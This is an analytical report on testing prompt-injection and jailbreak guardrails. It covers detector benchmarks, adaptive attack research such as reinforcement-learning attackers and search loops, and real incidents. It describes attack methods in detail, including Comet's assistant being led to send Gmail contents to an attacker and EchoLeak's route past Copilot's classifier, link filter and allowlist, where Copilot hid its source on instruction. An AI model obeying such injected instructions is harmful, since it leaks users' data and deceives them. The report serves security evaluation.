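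A detector can also fail on new texts because it was not built to detect that kind of text. *GuardNet* (2026), which introduces its own detector, reports that the second version of Protect AI's detector scored perfectly on a test set that overlapped with public data and zero on an unseen set, and presents this as evidence of memorisation. But the unseen set mixes harmful requests with harmless ones, and Protect AI built its detector to find injections, not harmful requests. In Fomin's test, the detector also caught 0% of harmful requests. It caught only 8% of indirect injections in the same test, which is a fairer criticism because it was built to find injections.

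### What happened to the attacks that got through

A few of these tests put a model behind the detector. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared the guardrails of three cloud platforms in early 2025 in *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*. It ran the same language model on each platform with every relevant filter at the strictest setting, then sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreak prompts chosen because they had worked before. Unit 42 did not name the platforms, so a buyer can't use the results to pick one.

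| | Jailbreak prompts blocked by the input filter (of 123) | Harmless prompts blocked by the input filter (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 65 | 1 |
| Platform 2 | 112 | 6 |
| Platform 3 | 114 | 131 |

If the test had not included harmless prompts, Platforms 2 and 3 would have looked equally good. But Platform 3 would have been very frustrating to use at this setting, because the harmless prompts it blocked included 95 mathematics questions.

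Unit 42 reports that Platform 1's input filter missed 51 of 123 jailbreak prompts and blocked 65, which leaves seven unaccounted for. Only five of the 51 produced a harmful answer, mostly because the model refused to cooperate. The evasion rate was 41%, but the attack success rate was about 4%. None of the prompts that got past the input filters on Platforms 2 and 3 produced a harmful answer. In a separate run with the input filters off, the model alone blocked 109 of the 123 prompts.

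Missed prompt injections should be discounted less than missed jailbreaks, because models are less likely to refuse them. Providers train models to refuse requests for malware or violence, so a jailbreak that gets past the detector still has to overcome that training. But an injected instruction might be to forward a document, which an email assistant does every day. In Biswas's test, the small models obeyed roughly 40% of the injections that the larger detectors missed.

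Suisa and Oxenberg (2026), in *When Model Guardrails Break*, tested AprielGuard on its own, without a model behind it. AprielGuard is a free guardrail from ServiceNow that screens for both harmful content and attacks. Suisa and Oxenberg work for Lasso, which sells AI security products. Lasso's software disguised basic malicious prompts in many ways to produce about 1,500 attacks, and AprielGuard missed 42.2% of them.

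Suisa and Oxenberg counted every attack the guardrail missed as a successful compromise, which they labeled "hacked". They say they wanted to isolate the guardrail, which is reasonable, and the 42.2% is a legitimate evasion rate. But they also say that 232 jailbreak prompts allowed "the generation of responses that should have been restricted", even though the test included no model to generate responses.

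Other details of the test are also hard to reconcile. The testers attribute part of the weakness to less common encodings, but AprielGuard caught 88.3% and 81.7% of the attacks in the two encodings they single out, compared with 57.8% overall. Most of the misses must have come from techniques for which they give no breakdown. They also report 1,014 bypasses of custom policy rules, although only about 645 attacks got through, so a single attack must be able to count as several bypasses. They report no results for harmless prompts and no reply from ServiceNow. The test is a good reason to try AprielGuard on one's own attacks before relying on it, but its 42.2% miss rate can't be compared with Unit 42's figures to rank it against the cloud platforms.

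### Sellers that rank their rivals

GuardionAI sells a detector called ModernGuard and publishes a leaderboard on which ModernGuard comes first. GuardionAI's *Runtime Guardrail & LLM Security Benchmark* calls the results independent and presents them as a guide to choosing a vendor. The leaderboard ranks detectors by F1, a score that combines recall (the share of attacks that a detector catches) with precision (the share of its alarms that are real attacks).

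Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are. GuardionAI doesn't state what share of the test texts were attacks, but its figures imply that it was more than half. Attacks are much rarer in real traffic, so the last column below shows F1 recalculated from the same detection and false positive rates for traffic in which one text in 1,000 is an attack.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged | F1 on the leaderboard | F1 with one attack in 1,000 |
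|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernGuard | 84.6% | 16.3% | 86.3% | 1.0% |
| Microsoft Prompt Shield | 27.9% | 2.4% | 43.0% | 2.2% |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 10.7% | 4.7% | 18.7% | 0.4% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 5.7% | 0.3% | 10.8% | 2.8% |

Bedrock Guardrails rises from last to first, Prompt Shield stays second and ModernGuard drops to third. Bedrock Guardrails is still of little use because it misses 94% of attacks, but the change shows that the leaderboard's order depends on an unrealistic mix of texts. In 100,000 texts containing 100 attacks, ModernGuard would catch about 85 attacks and raise about 16,300 false alarms, while Prompt Shield would catch 28 and raise about 2,400.

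The thresholds were not equivalent either. GuardionAI set each product to "medium to medium-high" sensitivity, although the companies' scales don't match and Prompt Shield has none. At these settings, ModernGuard flagged nearly seven times as many harmless texts as Prompt Shield. Stricter settings for Model Armor and Bedrock Guardrails might have caught more attacks but also raised more false alarms. A fairer comparison would hold the false positive rate equal, as Liu did. ModernGuard might still do best, but we can't tell from the published figures.

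Small changes in set-up can greatly affect a detector's results. Fomin tested one language model as a detector with four differently worded sets of instructions, and it caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, depending on the wording. The wording that caught 93% also flagged 91% of harmless emails in one collection. A seller knows the best settings for its own product but may not know them for its rivals' products.

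Tests by firms that don't sell a detector can disagree with these figures just as sharply. *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, by the consultancy Wavestone, covers the same three cloud vendors and reports that their products blocked 95% to 97% of attacks, while GuardionAI reports that they caught 6% to 28%. Wavestone took its prompts from a public collection and connected a model to the guardrails. The difference could come from easier attacks, stricter settings or a different way of counting.

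Like GuardionAI, Alice tested its own product against competitors, running more than 28,000 prompts in 13 languages through its detector and five others. It included harmless prompts with alarming keywords, which is good practice. But when a company both trains a detector and assembles the test, its idea of what an attack looks like shapes both. Liu's results for PIGuard suggest that this could raise the detector's score a great deal, even if no text is copied between the training data and the test.

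The developer of a product also has a reason to publicise the tests on which it does well. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that Granite Guardian 3.2 5B was among the top three on GuardBench, a benchmark for harmful-content guardrails built by researchers at the European Commission. The same model came seventh of ten in Young's test. The two tests used different prompts, so both results may be correct.

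Mindgard's interest is less direct. It sells red-teaming, so it benefits if detectors in general look weak, but it has no obvious reason to prefer Microsoft's to Meta's. Its choice of disguises and description of the results may well make the detectors look weaker than they are, but its ranking of the six detectors is less suspect. Mindgard published the original and altered texts from the study, so vendors and customers can rerun them on current versions of the detectors and add the harmless texts and the model that the study left out.

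## Experiments in which the attacker adapts to the guardrail

Most of the tests in the last section used fixed lists of attacks. Researchers study adaptive attacks by giving a person or a program repeated access to a guarded system, so that each attempt can build on the result of the previous one.

### How an adaptive attack works

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes an adaptive attack as a four-step loop. The attacker proposes attack texts, scores each by how close it came to the goal, selects the best, and updates the approach before proposing more. Human attackers do much the same when they try a text, look at the result and edit it.

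Scoring attempts is the hard part of automating an attack. If a program is trying to make the email assistant forward a contract, and its only feedback is whether the contract was sent, nearly all its early attempts score zero, and the scores don't separate near misses from hopeless attempts. Nasr and colleagues addressed this by having one language model read the target's response, rate the attempt from 1 to 10 and comment on it. Another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then used those comments to write new versions. The program kept a varied pool of promising texts to avoid settling on one idea too early, and it could make up to 800 attempts in each scenario.

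A search like this one improves the texts but leaves the attacking model unchanged. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model writes many texts, and training makes it more likely to write texts like the ones that worked. Gradient methods use the target's internal calculations to work out which tokens to change. Nasr and colleagues consider these methods unreliable against language models and used one on only a single defence.

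Attackers also differ in what they can see, and Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

- **Full knowledge:** the attacker has the target's files and can inspect its internal calculations, which gradient methods require.
- **Scores visible:** the attacker can submit any text and see the probabilities that the system assigns, such as a detector's confidence that the text is an attack.
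- **Outputs only:** the attacker sees the final answer or label and nothing else.

The attacker's level of knowledge depends partly on the product. Anyone who downloads Meta's Prompt Guard has full knowledge of it, while a customer testing Microsoft's Prompt Shields sees only a true or false result. A scammer who emails a stranger's assistant may see less than any of these levels allows, because the scammer often gets no response unless the attack works.

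Extra access helps attackers. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's models against teams of AI agents that shared notes. With 150 attempts per scenario, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted the attacks in 73% of scenarios when the attackers could not see its reasoning and in 61% when they could.

### Twelve defences that had looked strong

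Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve defences, ten against prompt injection and two mainly against jailbreaks. Some add instructions or markers to the prompt, some train the model to resist attacks, four are detectors, and two rely on a secret that the attacker isn't supposed to know. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

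The table shows part of the results from AgentDojo, the simulated office environment that Liu also used. Nasr and colleagues ran the attacks in 80 scenarios and counted a success when the agent carried out the attacker's task. The figures are therefore attack success rates for a detector and a model together, not evasion rates. The fixed attack is a well-known template that comes with AgentDojo.

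| Guardrail | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed without attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |
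| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

MELON and PIGuard would have looked close to perfect to a buyer who ran only the fixed attack. MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request with a request to summarise the second time, and treats any tool call that appears in both runs as the attacker's work. This depends on the attacker not knowing about the second run. When Nasr and colleagues told the attacking program how MELON works, it soon found texts that gave their instruction only during the first run. The attack's success rate with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as the model rose from 76% to 95%.

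Prompt Guard, Model Armor and spotlighting barely reduced the success of the fixed attack in tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the adaptive search had little protection to overcome.

PIGuard was the hardest detector to beat, but the agent it protected completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a guardrail. Nasr and colleagues doubt that such detectors would seem as strong if they were tuned to an acceptable false positive rate.

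The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of guardrail. GPT-5 Mini with no guardrail resisted the search better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with any guardrail in the table except PIGuard. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a guardrail, so testing GPT-5 Mini with it could not have shown whether any of the guardrails helped.

The fixed attack also tries only one text per scenario, while the adaptive search could try 800, so some of the increase between the two columns comes from more attempts rather than better ones. But where the search succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was only 13 to 110, depending on the model and guardrail, and most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200.

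Training the model to resist prompt injection was no more effective. The adaptive search succeeded in 96% of scenarios against the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign, which had done well on older benchmarks.

Many of the successful texts presented the attacker's task as a routine step that the agent had to finish before it could do what the user wanted. Office email contains many genuine requests of this kind, so a detector strict enough to flag the attacks would also flag many of them.

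Nasr and colleagues warn that their results should not be used to rank the defences, because they used each developer's own benchmark where they could and picked the attack that seemed most likely to work against each defence. They also say that detectors are useful, if limited, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

The study also left out designs that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attacks would be bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The results therefore say little about guardrails that limit what an agent can do. (Such designs suit fewer tasks, since an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do next.)

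Guardrails in ordinary code can work well against an adaptive attacker. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacking program that spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract secrets from nine differently protected systems. Every guardrail that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that didn't fail was code that checked each answer before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Protecting a secret is probably easier than most guardrail tasks, because a developer who knows the secret can check for it directly. It is harder for code to detect that a normal-looking email is being sent for the wrong reason.

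### People against software

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 entrants. Entrants wrote text that the system inserted into a tool result, then watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether a guardrail was present. Between them, the entrants beat all 40 challenges.

The share of submissions that succeeded is a poor measure of how well the guardrails worked. In some challenges it rounds to 0.0%, even though someone succeeded. In others it was higher with a guardrail than without. For example, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, but 23.8% succeeded when Prompt Guard was added. Prompt Guard is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The contest paid $200 for the shortest successful text in each challenge, so people who had found a working attack had good reason to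 keep submitting shorter versions of it.

Twenty-nine scenarios appeared in both the contest and the automated tests. The entrants together succeeded in all 29, and the automated search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors the entrants, because a scenario counted as a human success if any of up to about 500 people, working independently, managed it, while the search had a single run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. One run of the search was therefore roughly as good as one dedicated person, and several runs would probably have brought its success rate closer to the entrants' combined rate.

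The comparison is also more than a year old. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks from a large public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude, and suggest that human red-teaming may be running out of room. But people wrote those attacks for other models, so the replays don't show how the same people would do with a fresh attempt at the new ones. (A later section covers OpenAI's comparison between people and its own attacking model, GPT-Red.)

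### How strong an attacker should a buyer assume?

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous resources because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much work it would take. They argue that a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in a day is not secure in the way that good encryption is. Their approach is a fair test of a claim to "stop" prompt injection, but a buyer usually wants to know how much a guardrail would reduce the harm from the attackers their company is likely to face.

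Those attackers work under limits that the experiments remove. A scammer seldom knows what the user will ask the assistant to do, gets little feedback, and risks discovery with every failed email. In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) give their attacking program the user's task and hundreds of attempts per scenario, which they call deliberately permissive. In their view, the resulting success rates do not estimate the risk in real use. The rates don't set an upper limit on that risk either, since other attackers may use methods the program does not try.

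However, an attacker can do the trial and error somewhere else. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write injections, letting it see only the target's outputs. Almost every early attempt in such training fails, so the attacking model has little to learn from. An earlier program, RL-Hammer, addresses this by training the attacking model against an unprotected model as well as the protected one. PISmith instead pushes the attacking model to keep its injections varied while successes are rare, and gives those successes extra weight.

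Yin and colleagues trained PISmith on 100 examples from one set of questions, then used it against the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign on 13 sets of tasks, 12 of them new to it. On average, a single attempt succeeded 87% of the time, and at least one of ten attempts succeeded in nearly every case. RL-Hammer succeeded 48% of the time with one attempt and 70% with ten, and fixed attacks succeeded 4% to 7% of the time. A company monitoring its own mailbox would have seen only one suspicious email and none of the training attempts that preceded it.

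In *Heads of Security* (2026), each RL-Hammer attacker trained for 1,240 steps with 80 attempts per step, or about 99,000 attempts in total, before it faced any of the 100 goals in the final test. A success rate "in one try" does not count these training attempts.

A weak attacker can also make a model look more secure than it is. PISmith's first version succeeded in 38% of AgentDojo scenarios against GPT-5-nano when it had ten attempts. After Yin and colleagues trained PISmith on a wider range of tasks, it succeeded in 75% against the same model.

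Kurakin and colleagues measured several of these effects separately. When Argon itself wrote the attacks, their most resistant target, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood them in 87% of scenarios with 150 attempts allowed and in 66% with 320. When the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote them, Argon withstood them in every scenario at 150 attempts.

Letting the attacker remember what worked made an even bigger difference. In two tests, Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash, starting with no stored strategies. The target resisted in 35% of scenarios when Argon had to start afresh in each one, but in only 5% when Argon could save what had worked and use it in later scenarios. Real attackers remember what worked, so a test that resets the attacker each time may considerably overstate how well the guardrail works.

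These percentages don't predict how often attackers could commit theft, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's separate defences against injection and had their attackers aim for harmless but irrelevant actions, such as recording a blood pressure reading when the user had asked to book a tutor. They chose harmless goals to test whether the model obeys the wrong person, without any training to avoid obviously harmful acts affecting the result. A model that obeyed in these tests might still refuse to send money to a stranger.

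It therefore seems right for a company to assume an unlimited attacker when deciding what an assistant may do. If one successful injection could empty an account, the company should plan for it to happen and restrict the assistant's permissions. The assumption is much less useful for choosing between two detectors, because both will probably fail against such an attacker. To compare them, a buyer needs attack success rates at several stated attack budgets, the name of the attacking model, and a description of what information it could access and retain.

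Some developers now publish tests against attackers that adapt to their guardrails. *AttriGuard* (2026) presents a new guardrail and tests it against an attacker that reads a description of the guardrail, learns which tool calls it blocked, and has 200 attempts per case. *AgentSecBench* (2026) instead gives every guardrail the same attack, on the grounds that a comparison means little if one guardrail faced a stronger attack than another. This leaves out attackers who adapt over several turns. Giving each guardrail the same attacker and number of attempts, but letting the attacker change the text, would keep most of the fairness.

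### Many attacks or many kinds of attack

Developers also collect successful attacks and retrain models to ignore them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the expectation that a larger collection gives better protection by running PISmith and RL-Hammer against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith hijacked the model in 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer hijacked it in 33% and collected 4,282.

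He and colleagues then retrained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with three methods that neither had been trained on. The most effective method succeeded in 19 of 40 tasks against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection, and in 11 of 40 against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

They repeated the comparison with another model and another retraining method, in which the model learns to copy correct actions. They also added a third collection, from their own attack program, which is part of PIPETTE. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 40, in which the most successful attack worked on the retrained model.

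| Model and retraining method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying correct actions | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, copying correct actions | 6 | 8 | 2 |

For both models, PISmith's collection was the larger of the first two, but it gave weaker protection in three of the four set-ups. In two of those three, the difference was only one or two tasks, so the evidence that more attacks weakened protection comes mainly from the first row. Forty tasks is also a small sample, and these were unusually hard because He and colleagues chose tasks where fixed attacks had already worked on the unprotected Qwen3-4B. The results better support the weaker claim that thousands of extra attacks need not improve protection.

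PIPETTE's collection was the largest, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, and it gave the best protection in every row, so a large collection did no harm in itself. The number of attacks alone didn't predict whether protection would be better or worse.

He and colleagues think that variety explains much of the difference. Once an attacking program finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it gets the same reward for repeating the trick on the next task as for finding a new one. PISmith and RL-Hammer both have features meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers found that it could satisfy such a measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

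PIPETTE tries to reward new techniques instead. A language model describes how each successful attack redirects the agent, and software groups the descriptions into a list of techniques. The attacking program gets extra reward when it succeeds in a way the list doesn't cover. By this measure, the other two programs found few new techniques after the early part of training. He and colleagues acknowledge that they have not checked the measure against human judgement. They also acknowledge that the collections differ in size and in how the programs sampled them, so lack of variety may not be the whole explanation.

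Adaptive attackers succeeded in at most 10% of the 40 tasks against the complete PIPETTE method, which includes its own way of retraining. This held on the three models tested, with around 250 attempts per task. However, a small model with four billion parameters wrote these attacks from general instructions that did not account for how PIPETTE works. Given what Kurakin and colleagues found about stronger attackers, 10% is probably too optimistic.

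Damianakis and Psounis count techniques more directly. Their program, AutoPI, works through a published list of 34 techniques and records which succeed at least once. Against Qwen3.6-35B in AgentDojo, more than 90% did, compared with no more than 65% for any of three rival programs. AutoPI has an advantage here because it writes its attacks from the same list used for scoring. One rival still had a higher attack success rate at equal cost, so a program can succeed in more scenarios while revealing fewer kinds of weakness.

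A Google test shows how much a general attacker can miss. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted attack in 60% of scenarios when the attacker could choose any technique, but in only 36% when it had to use one technique that imitates the structure of a conversation. The unrestricted attacker could have used that technique too, but evidently didn't pursue it far enough.

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, uses PIPETTE to argue that when a vendor says it has tested an agent against thousands of successful attacks, it is reasonable to ask how many were the same attack. A buyer can ask the vendor to group the attacks by technique and give the success rate for each group, since an attacker needs only one technique that works.

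## Penetration tests and vulnerability reports on complete products

The adaptive attackers in the last section mostly worked in simulated offices, against a model with a single guardrail. Penetration testers attack the finished product, with its real permissions and all its safeguards. Outside researchers also test products without being hired to, and send the vendor their findings in a vulnerability report.

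### How an engagement runs

Suppose the company behind the email assistant hires two testers for two weeks. The company and the testers first agree on the scope, which might include the assistant and its mail and calendar tools but exclude the billing system. They also agree on which accounts the testers may attack and whom to call if something breaks. (A later section covers legal permission.) The testers may get only a customer's account, or also the developer's instructions, the source code and the logs. The extra access saves them hours of guesswork, although a real attacker might not have it.

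The testers then draw up a threat model, which maps the data the assistant can reach, the places where an outsider can put text, and the ways data can leave. OWASP advises them to check that each safeguard works under normal conditions before attacking it, since otherwise they can't tell a guardrail that failed from one that never worked. If the product searches a document store, they should plant the attack in a document and let the real software index and retrieve it, because pasting the text into the prompt would skip any filters along the way. Because a model can respond differently to the same text, they should repeat each attack and report how often it worked.

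Some companies automate part of this work. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties and security tests, sells a software agent that tries injections over several turns and records each successful attack so the client can reproduce it. In *From Guardrails to Proof*, Singh and Bozdemir present the agent as a complement to human testers, who are better at inventing unusual chains of attack.

Each finding in the report normally has a description, steps to reproduce it, a severity rating and advice on how to fix it. For agents, OWASP suggests rating severity by how much the agent can do unsupervised, whether the effect lasts into later sessions or spreads to other agents, and whether anyone can undo it. The client fixes the flaws, and the testers repeat their attacks if the contract includes a retest.

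Many findings have nothing to do with the guardrail. The security firm SRLabs reports in *AI Security* that the easiest way into the AI systems it has tested was an ordinary mistake, such as a debugging page left on or an account with too many privileges. Cobalt, another testing firm, rated 32% of its findings in AI systems as high risk, compared with 12% of its findings overall, according to a press release in TechIntelPro's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in Last Year* (2026). These percentages are shares of findings, so they don't show how many systems had a serious flaw or how many of the flaws involved injection.

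The client receives the full report. A company thinking of buying the assistant usually sees much less, perhaps a letter confirming that a test took place, a summary or a blog post. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched for information available publicly by the end of 2025 on 30 widely used agents. They found safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four, and left 135 of the 240 safety entries blank because they found no public information.

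### Comet: a commissioned test and what came after

Perplexity's browser, Comet, has a sidebar AI assistant that can read pages, search the browsing history and operate the browser much as a person would. It acts within the user's logged-in sessions, so if the user is logged in to Gmail, it can read their mail. Perplexity hired the security consultancy Trail of Bits to test these features before launch. The audit took place in April 2025, and Comet launched on 9 July (SiliconANGLE, *Perplexity introduces Comet browser with AI-powered automation tools*, 2025). Trail of Bits published its account, *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, in February 2026.

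The testers' threat model divided Comet into the user's computer, which holds the cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which run the assistant's sessions. They then looked at the tools that carry data between the two, such as tools to fetch a URL or control the browser. An attacker who could direct these tools could read a private page and send its contents elsewhere.

They developed four techniques: instructions that claim to explain how to summarise the page, fake security checks, fake system messages and fake user messages. They used these to build five working attacks. In each, the user asked the assistant to summarise a page that the attacker controlled, and the assistant sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server.

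The model followed instructions in a web page, and nothing outside the model stopped it from opening the mailbox or sending the contents to a stranger. Trail of Bits attributes the flaws to the product not treating outside content as untrusted. The audit doesn't describe a detector or list the safeguards that were on, so it is good evidence about the product but not about any particular guardrail.

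The testers accidentally misspelled words in one attack. When they corrected the spelling, the assistant recognised the message as fraudulent and ignored it. Trail of Bits concludes that the attack worked only because of the mistakes. That may be right, but the company doesn't state how many times it ran each version, and a model whose responses vary from run to run could produce the same pattern by chance. Either way, a tester who had started with the correct spelling might have concluded that the attack didn't work.

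In the post, Perplexity's head of security, Kyle Polley, says the work helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Trail of Bits refers readers to Perplexity for details of the fixes and does not report a retest.

On 25 July, 16 days after the launch, a researcher at Brave found that Comet would still leak data from Gmail when a user asked it to summarise a page. Brave makes a competing browser and was building its own assistant. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes an attack hidden in a Reddit comment. The assistant looked up the user's email address, requested a login code for their Perplexity account, read the code in Gmail and posted the address and code in a reply to the comment. The attacker could then take over the account. The attacker needed only to be able to post a comment on a page that someone might summarise.

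Polley's statement could still be accurate if "these gaps" meant the five attacks that Trail of Bits demonstrated. Stopping five known attacks is much easier than making an assistant ignore instructions in web pages. Chaikin and Sahib say Comet passed such pages to its model without separating them from the user's request.

A flaw can remain after a successful retest, as the history of this fix shows. Perplexity made a first fix within two days, and Brave found it incomplete the next day. On 13 August the flaw appeared to be gone. After publishing its account on 20 August, Brave tested again and found that Perplexity still hadn't fully mitigated this kind of attack. In October, *Perplexing* (2025), by the security company ActiveFence, reported that hidden prompts could make Comet display phishing links. ActiveFence adds that Perplexity raised the flaw's severity rating after the initial disclosure.

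Perplexity has developed a detector, BrowseSafe, which it says catches 91% of injections, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes*. Later research by the company suggests that this figure isn't enough to show whether the browser is safe. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that some models recognised an injection when asked to look for one but followed the same injection while carrying out a user's task. Injections collected from real websites worked on only a few percent of tasks when replayed unchanged. When a program revised them using the agent's responses, they worked 79% of the time on average. Those agents ran in a test environment, so 79% is not an estimate for Comet with all its safeguards.

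### EchoLeak: four safeguards in a row

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. In January 2025, in a test nobody had commissioned, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal some of that information by sending an employee an email. They named the attack EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711.

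Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how the attack worked. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the attacker's email along with other material. Following the email's instructions, Copilot put an image in its answer and wrote the most sensitive information it could find into the image's web address. The employee's browser then tried to load the image, which sent the information to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

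To get that far, the attack had to pass four safeguards:

- **The injection classifier** should have kept the email away from the model. The researchers wrote the instructions as if to a human colleague and never mentioned AI, and the classifier missed them.
- **The link filter** should have removed outside links and images from Copilot's answer. It recognised the usual way of writing them but not an alternative format.
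- **The browser's list of approved sites** should have stopped the image from loading. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service was, and it would fetch any address it received.
- **Copilot's source references** should have shown the employee where the answer came from. The email asked its reader not to mention it, and Copilot complied.

The attacker also couldn't choose the employee's question, so the researchers sent one long email that repeated the instructions under headings on many office topics. This made Copilot more likely to retrieve the email. Ravia reports that this worked for questions on various subjects but gives no retrieval rate.

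Only the classifier's failure resembles the detection problems in earlier sections. Ravia considers such an email inherently difficult to detect, because its instructions could easily be meant for the recipient. The link filter and the list of approved sites failed because of more ordinary errors, which programmers can fix completely. If the filter had recognised every link format, the information could not have left by this route, even though the classifier missed the email and the model followed its instructions.

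*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. Microsoft said that customers didn't need to do anything and that it had no evidence of real attacks. *CVE-2025-32711* (INCIBE, 2025), the entry kept by Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical. Microsoft had rated Mindgard's evasion of Prompt Shield as only moderate, but Mindgard had not carried an attack through to stealing data.

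According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft now strips the alternative link format and embedded images from incoming outside content, and reportedly lets customers restrict Copilot's use of external messages. These changes block the route for sending data out and limit the outside content that reaches Copilot, but they don't show whether the classifier would catch another email that appears to address a colleague.

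Official advisories rarely fill that gap. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* describes another flaw that let an unauthorised attacker obtain information through Copilot. Microsoft had already "fully mitigated" it, and customers again didn't need to act. The advisory classifies the flaw as command injection but doesn't explain what route the attack took or which safeguard failed. Because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, customers can't install the old version to find out.

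The three best-documented cases compare as follows.

| | Trail of Bits on Comet | Chaikin and Sahib on Comet | Ravia on Microsoft 365 Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the safeguards were meant to do | Not described | Require a login code before anyone could enter the user's account | Keep injections from the model and outside links out of its answers |
| What the testers achieved | Copied the user's Gmail messages to their own server | Obtained what they needed to take over a Perplexity account | Extracted information from Copilot's context without a click |
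| Where the defence failed | The model obeyed the page, and nothing blocked its actions | The model obeyed a comment and could read the code in Gmail | The classifier, the model, the link filter and the list of approved sites |
| How the vendor responded | Said that it closed the gaps before launch | Issued fixes that proved incomplete | Fixed the flaw on its servers about four months after the report |

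### What a success or a clean report proves

One successful attack refutes a claim that a product "stops" prompt injection, at least for the version and configuration tested, and the vendor can confirm the attack by repeating the steps. But readers can't estimate a success rate from the public accounts, even roughly. Trail of Bits built five working attacks, and readers can't tell whether it tried ten ideas or several hundred. They also can't tell whether Comet or Copilot was easier to attack, because different people attacked them in different ways for unknown lengths of time.

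A report may have no findings purely by luck. If an attack works one time in 20, testers who try it once will miss it 95% of the time, and those who try it ten times will still miss it 60% of the time. Even thirty failures in a row are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a success rate of nearly 10%. These figures apply only to repeats of the same text, and a slightly different text may produce a different result, as Trail of Bits found with its spelling mistakes.

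Testers may also have little time for injection. Two testers working for two weeks have 160 hours between them. If they spend 40 on setup and threat modelling, 50 on ordinary software flaws and 30 on the report, they have 40 left for injection, or ten each for emails, attachments, calendar invitations and web pages. Teams in the email contest needed an average of 506 submissions to beat a language model acting as detector, which would take about 17 hours at two minutes per attempt. Testers working by hand could therefore run out of time on a route that a patient attacker would eventually get through, although attack software would help them.

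The choice of tools also affects what testers find. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares red-teaming an AI system with testing the security of a bank. A team can test the doors with lockpicks, but carrying them may arouse suspicion if the team also wants to talk its way past the staff. Likewise, testers with a library of jailbreak prompts may learn a lot about what the email assistant will say but very little about whether an incoming message can make it forward a contract. OWASP recommends listing every threat category the testers did not cover and treating each gap as a finding.

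### How to read a report

Six details determine how much a buyer can learn from a published test. The table applies them to the two longest accounts.

| What to look for | Comet audit by Trail of Bits | EchoLeak account by Ravia |
|---|---|---|
| Version and configuration | A build from before the launch, with no version number | The live service in early 2025, with no version number |
| Guardrails on or off | Not stated | The classifier, link filter and list of approved sites were on |
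| Injection routes covered | A web page that the user asks to summarise | An email from outside the organisation |
| Effort | Not stated | Not stated |
| Failed attempts | One: the attack with corrected spelling | Several: ordinary links, a directly loaded image, and a SharePoint route that needed the user's cooperation |
| Retest | None reported | None reported |

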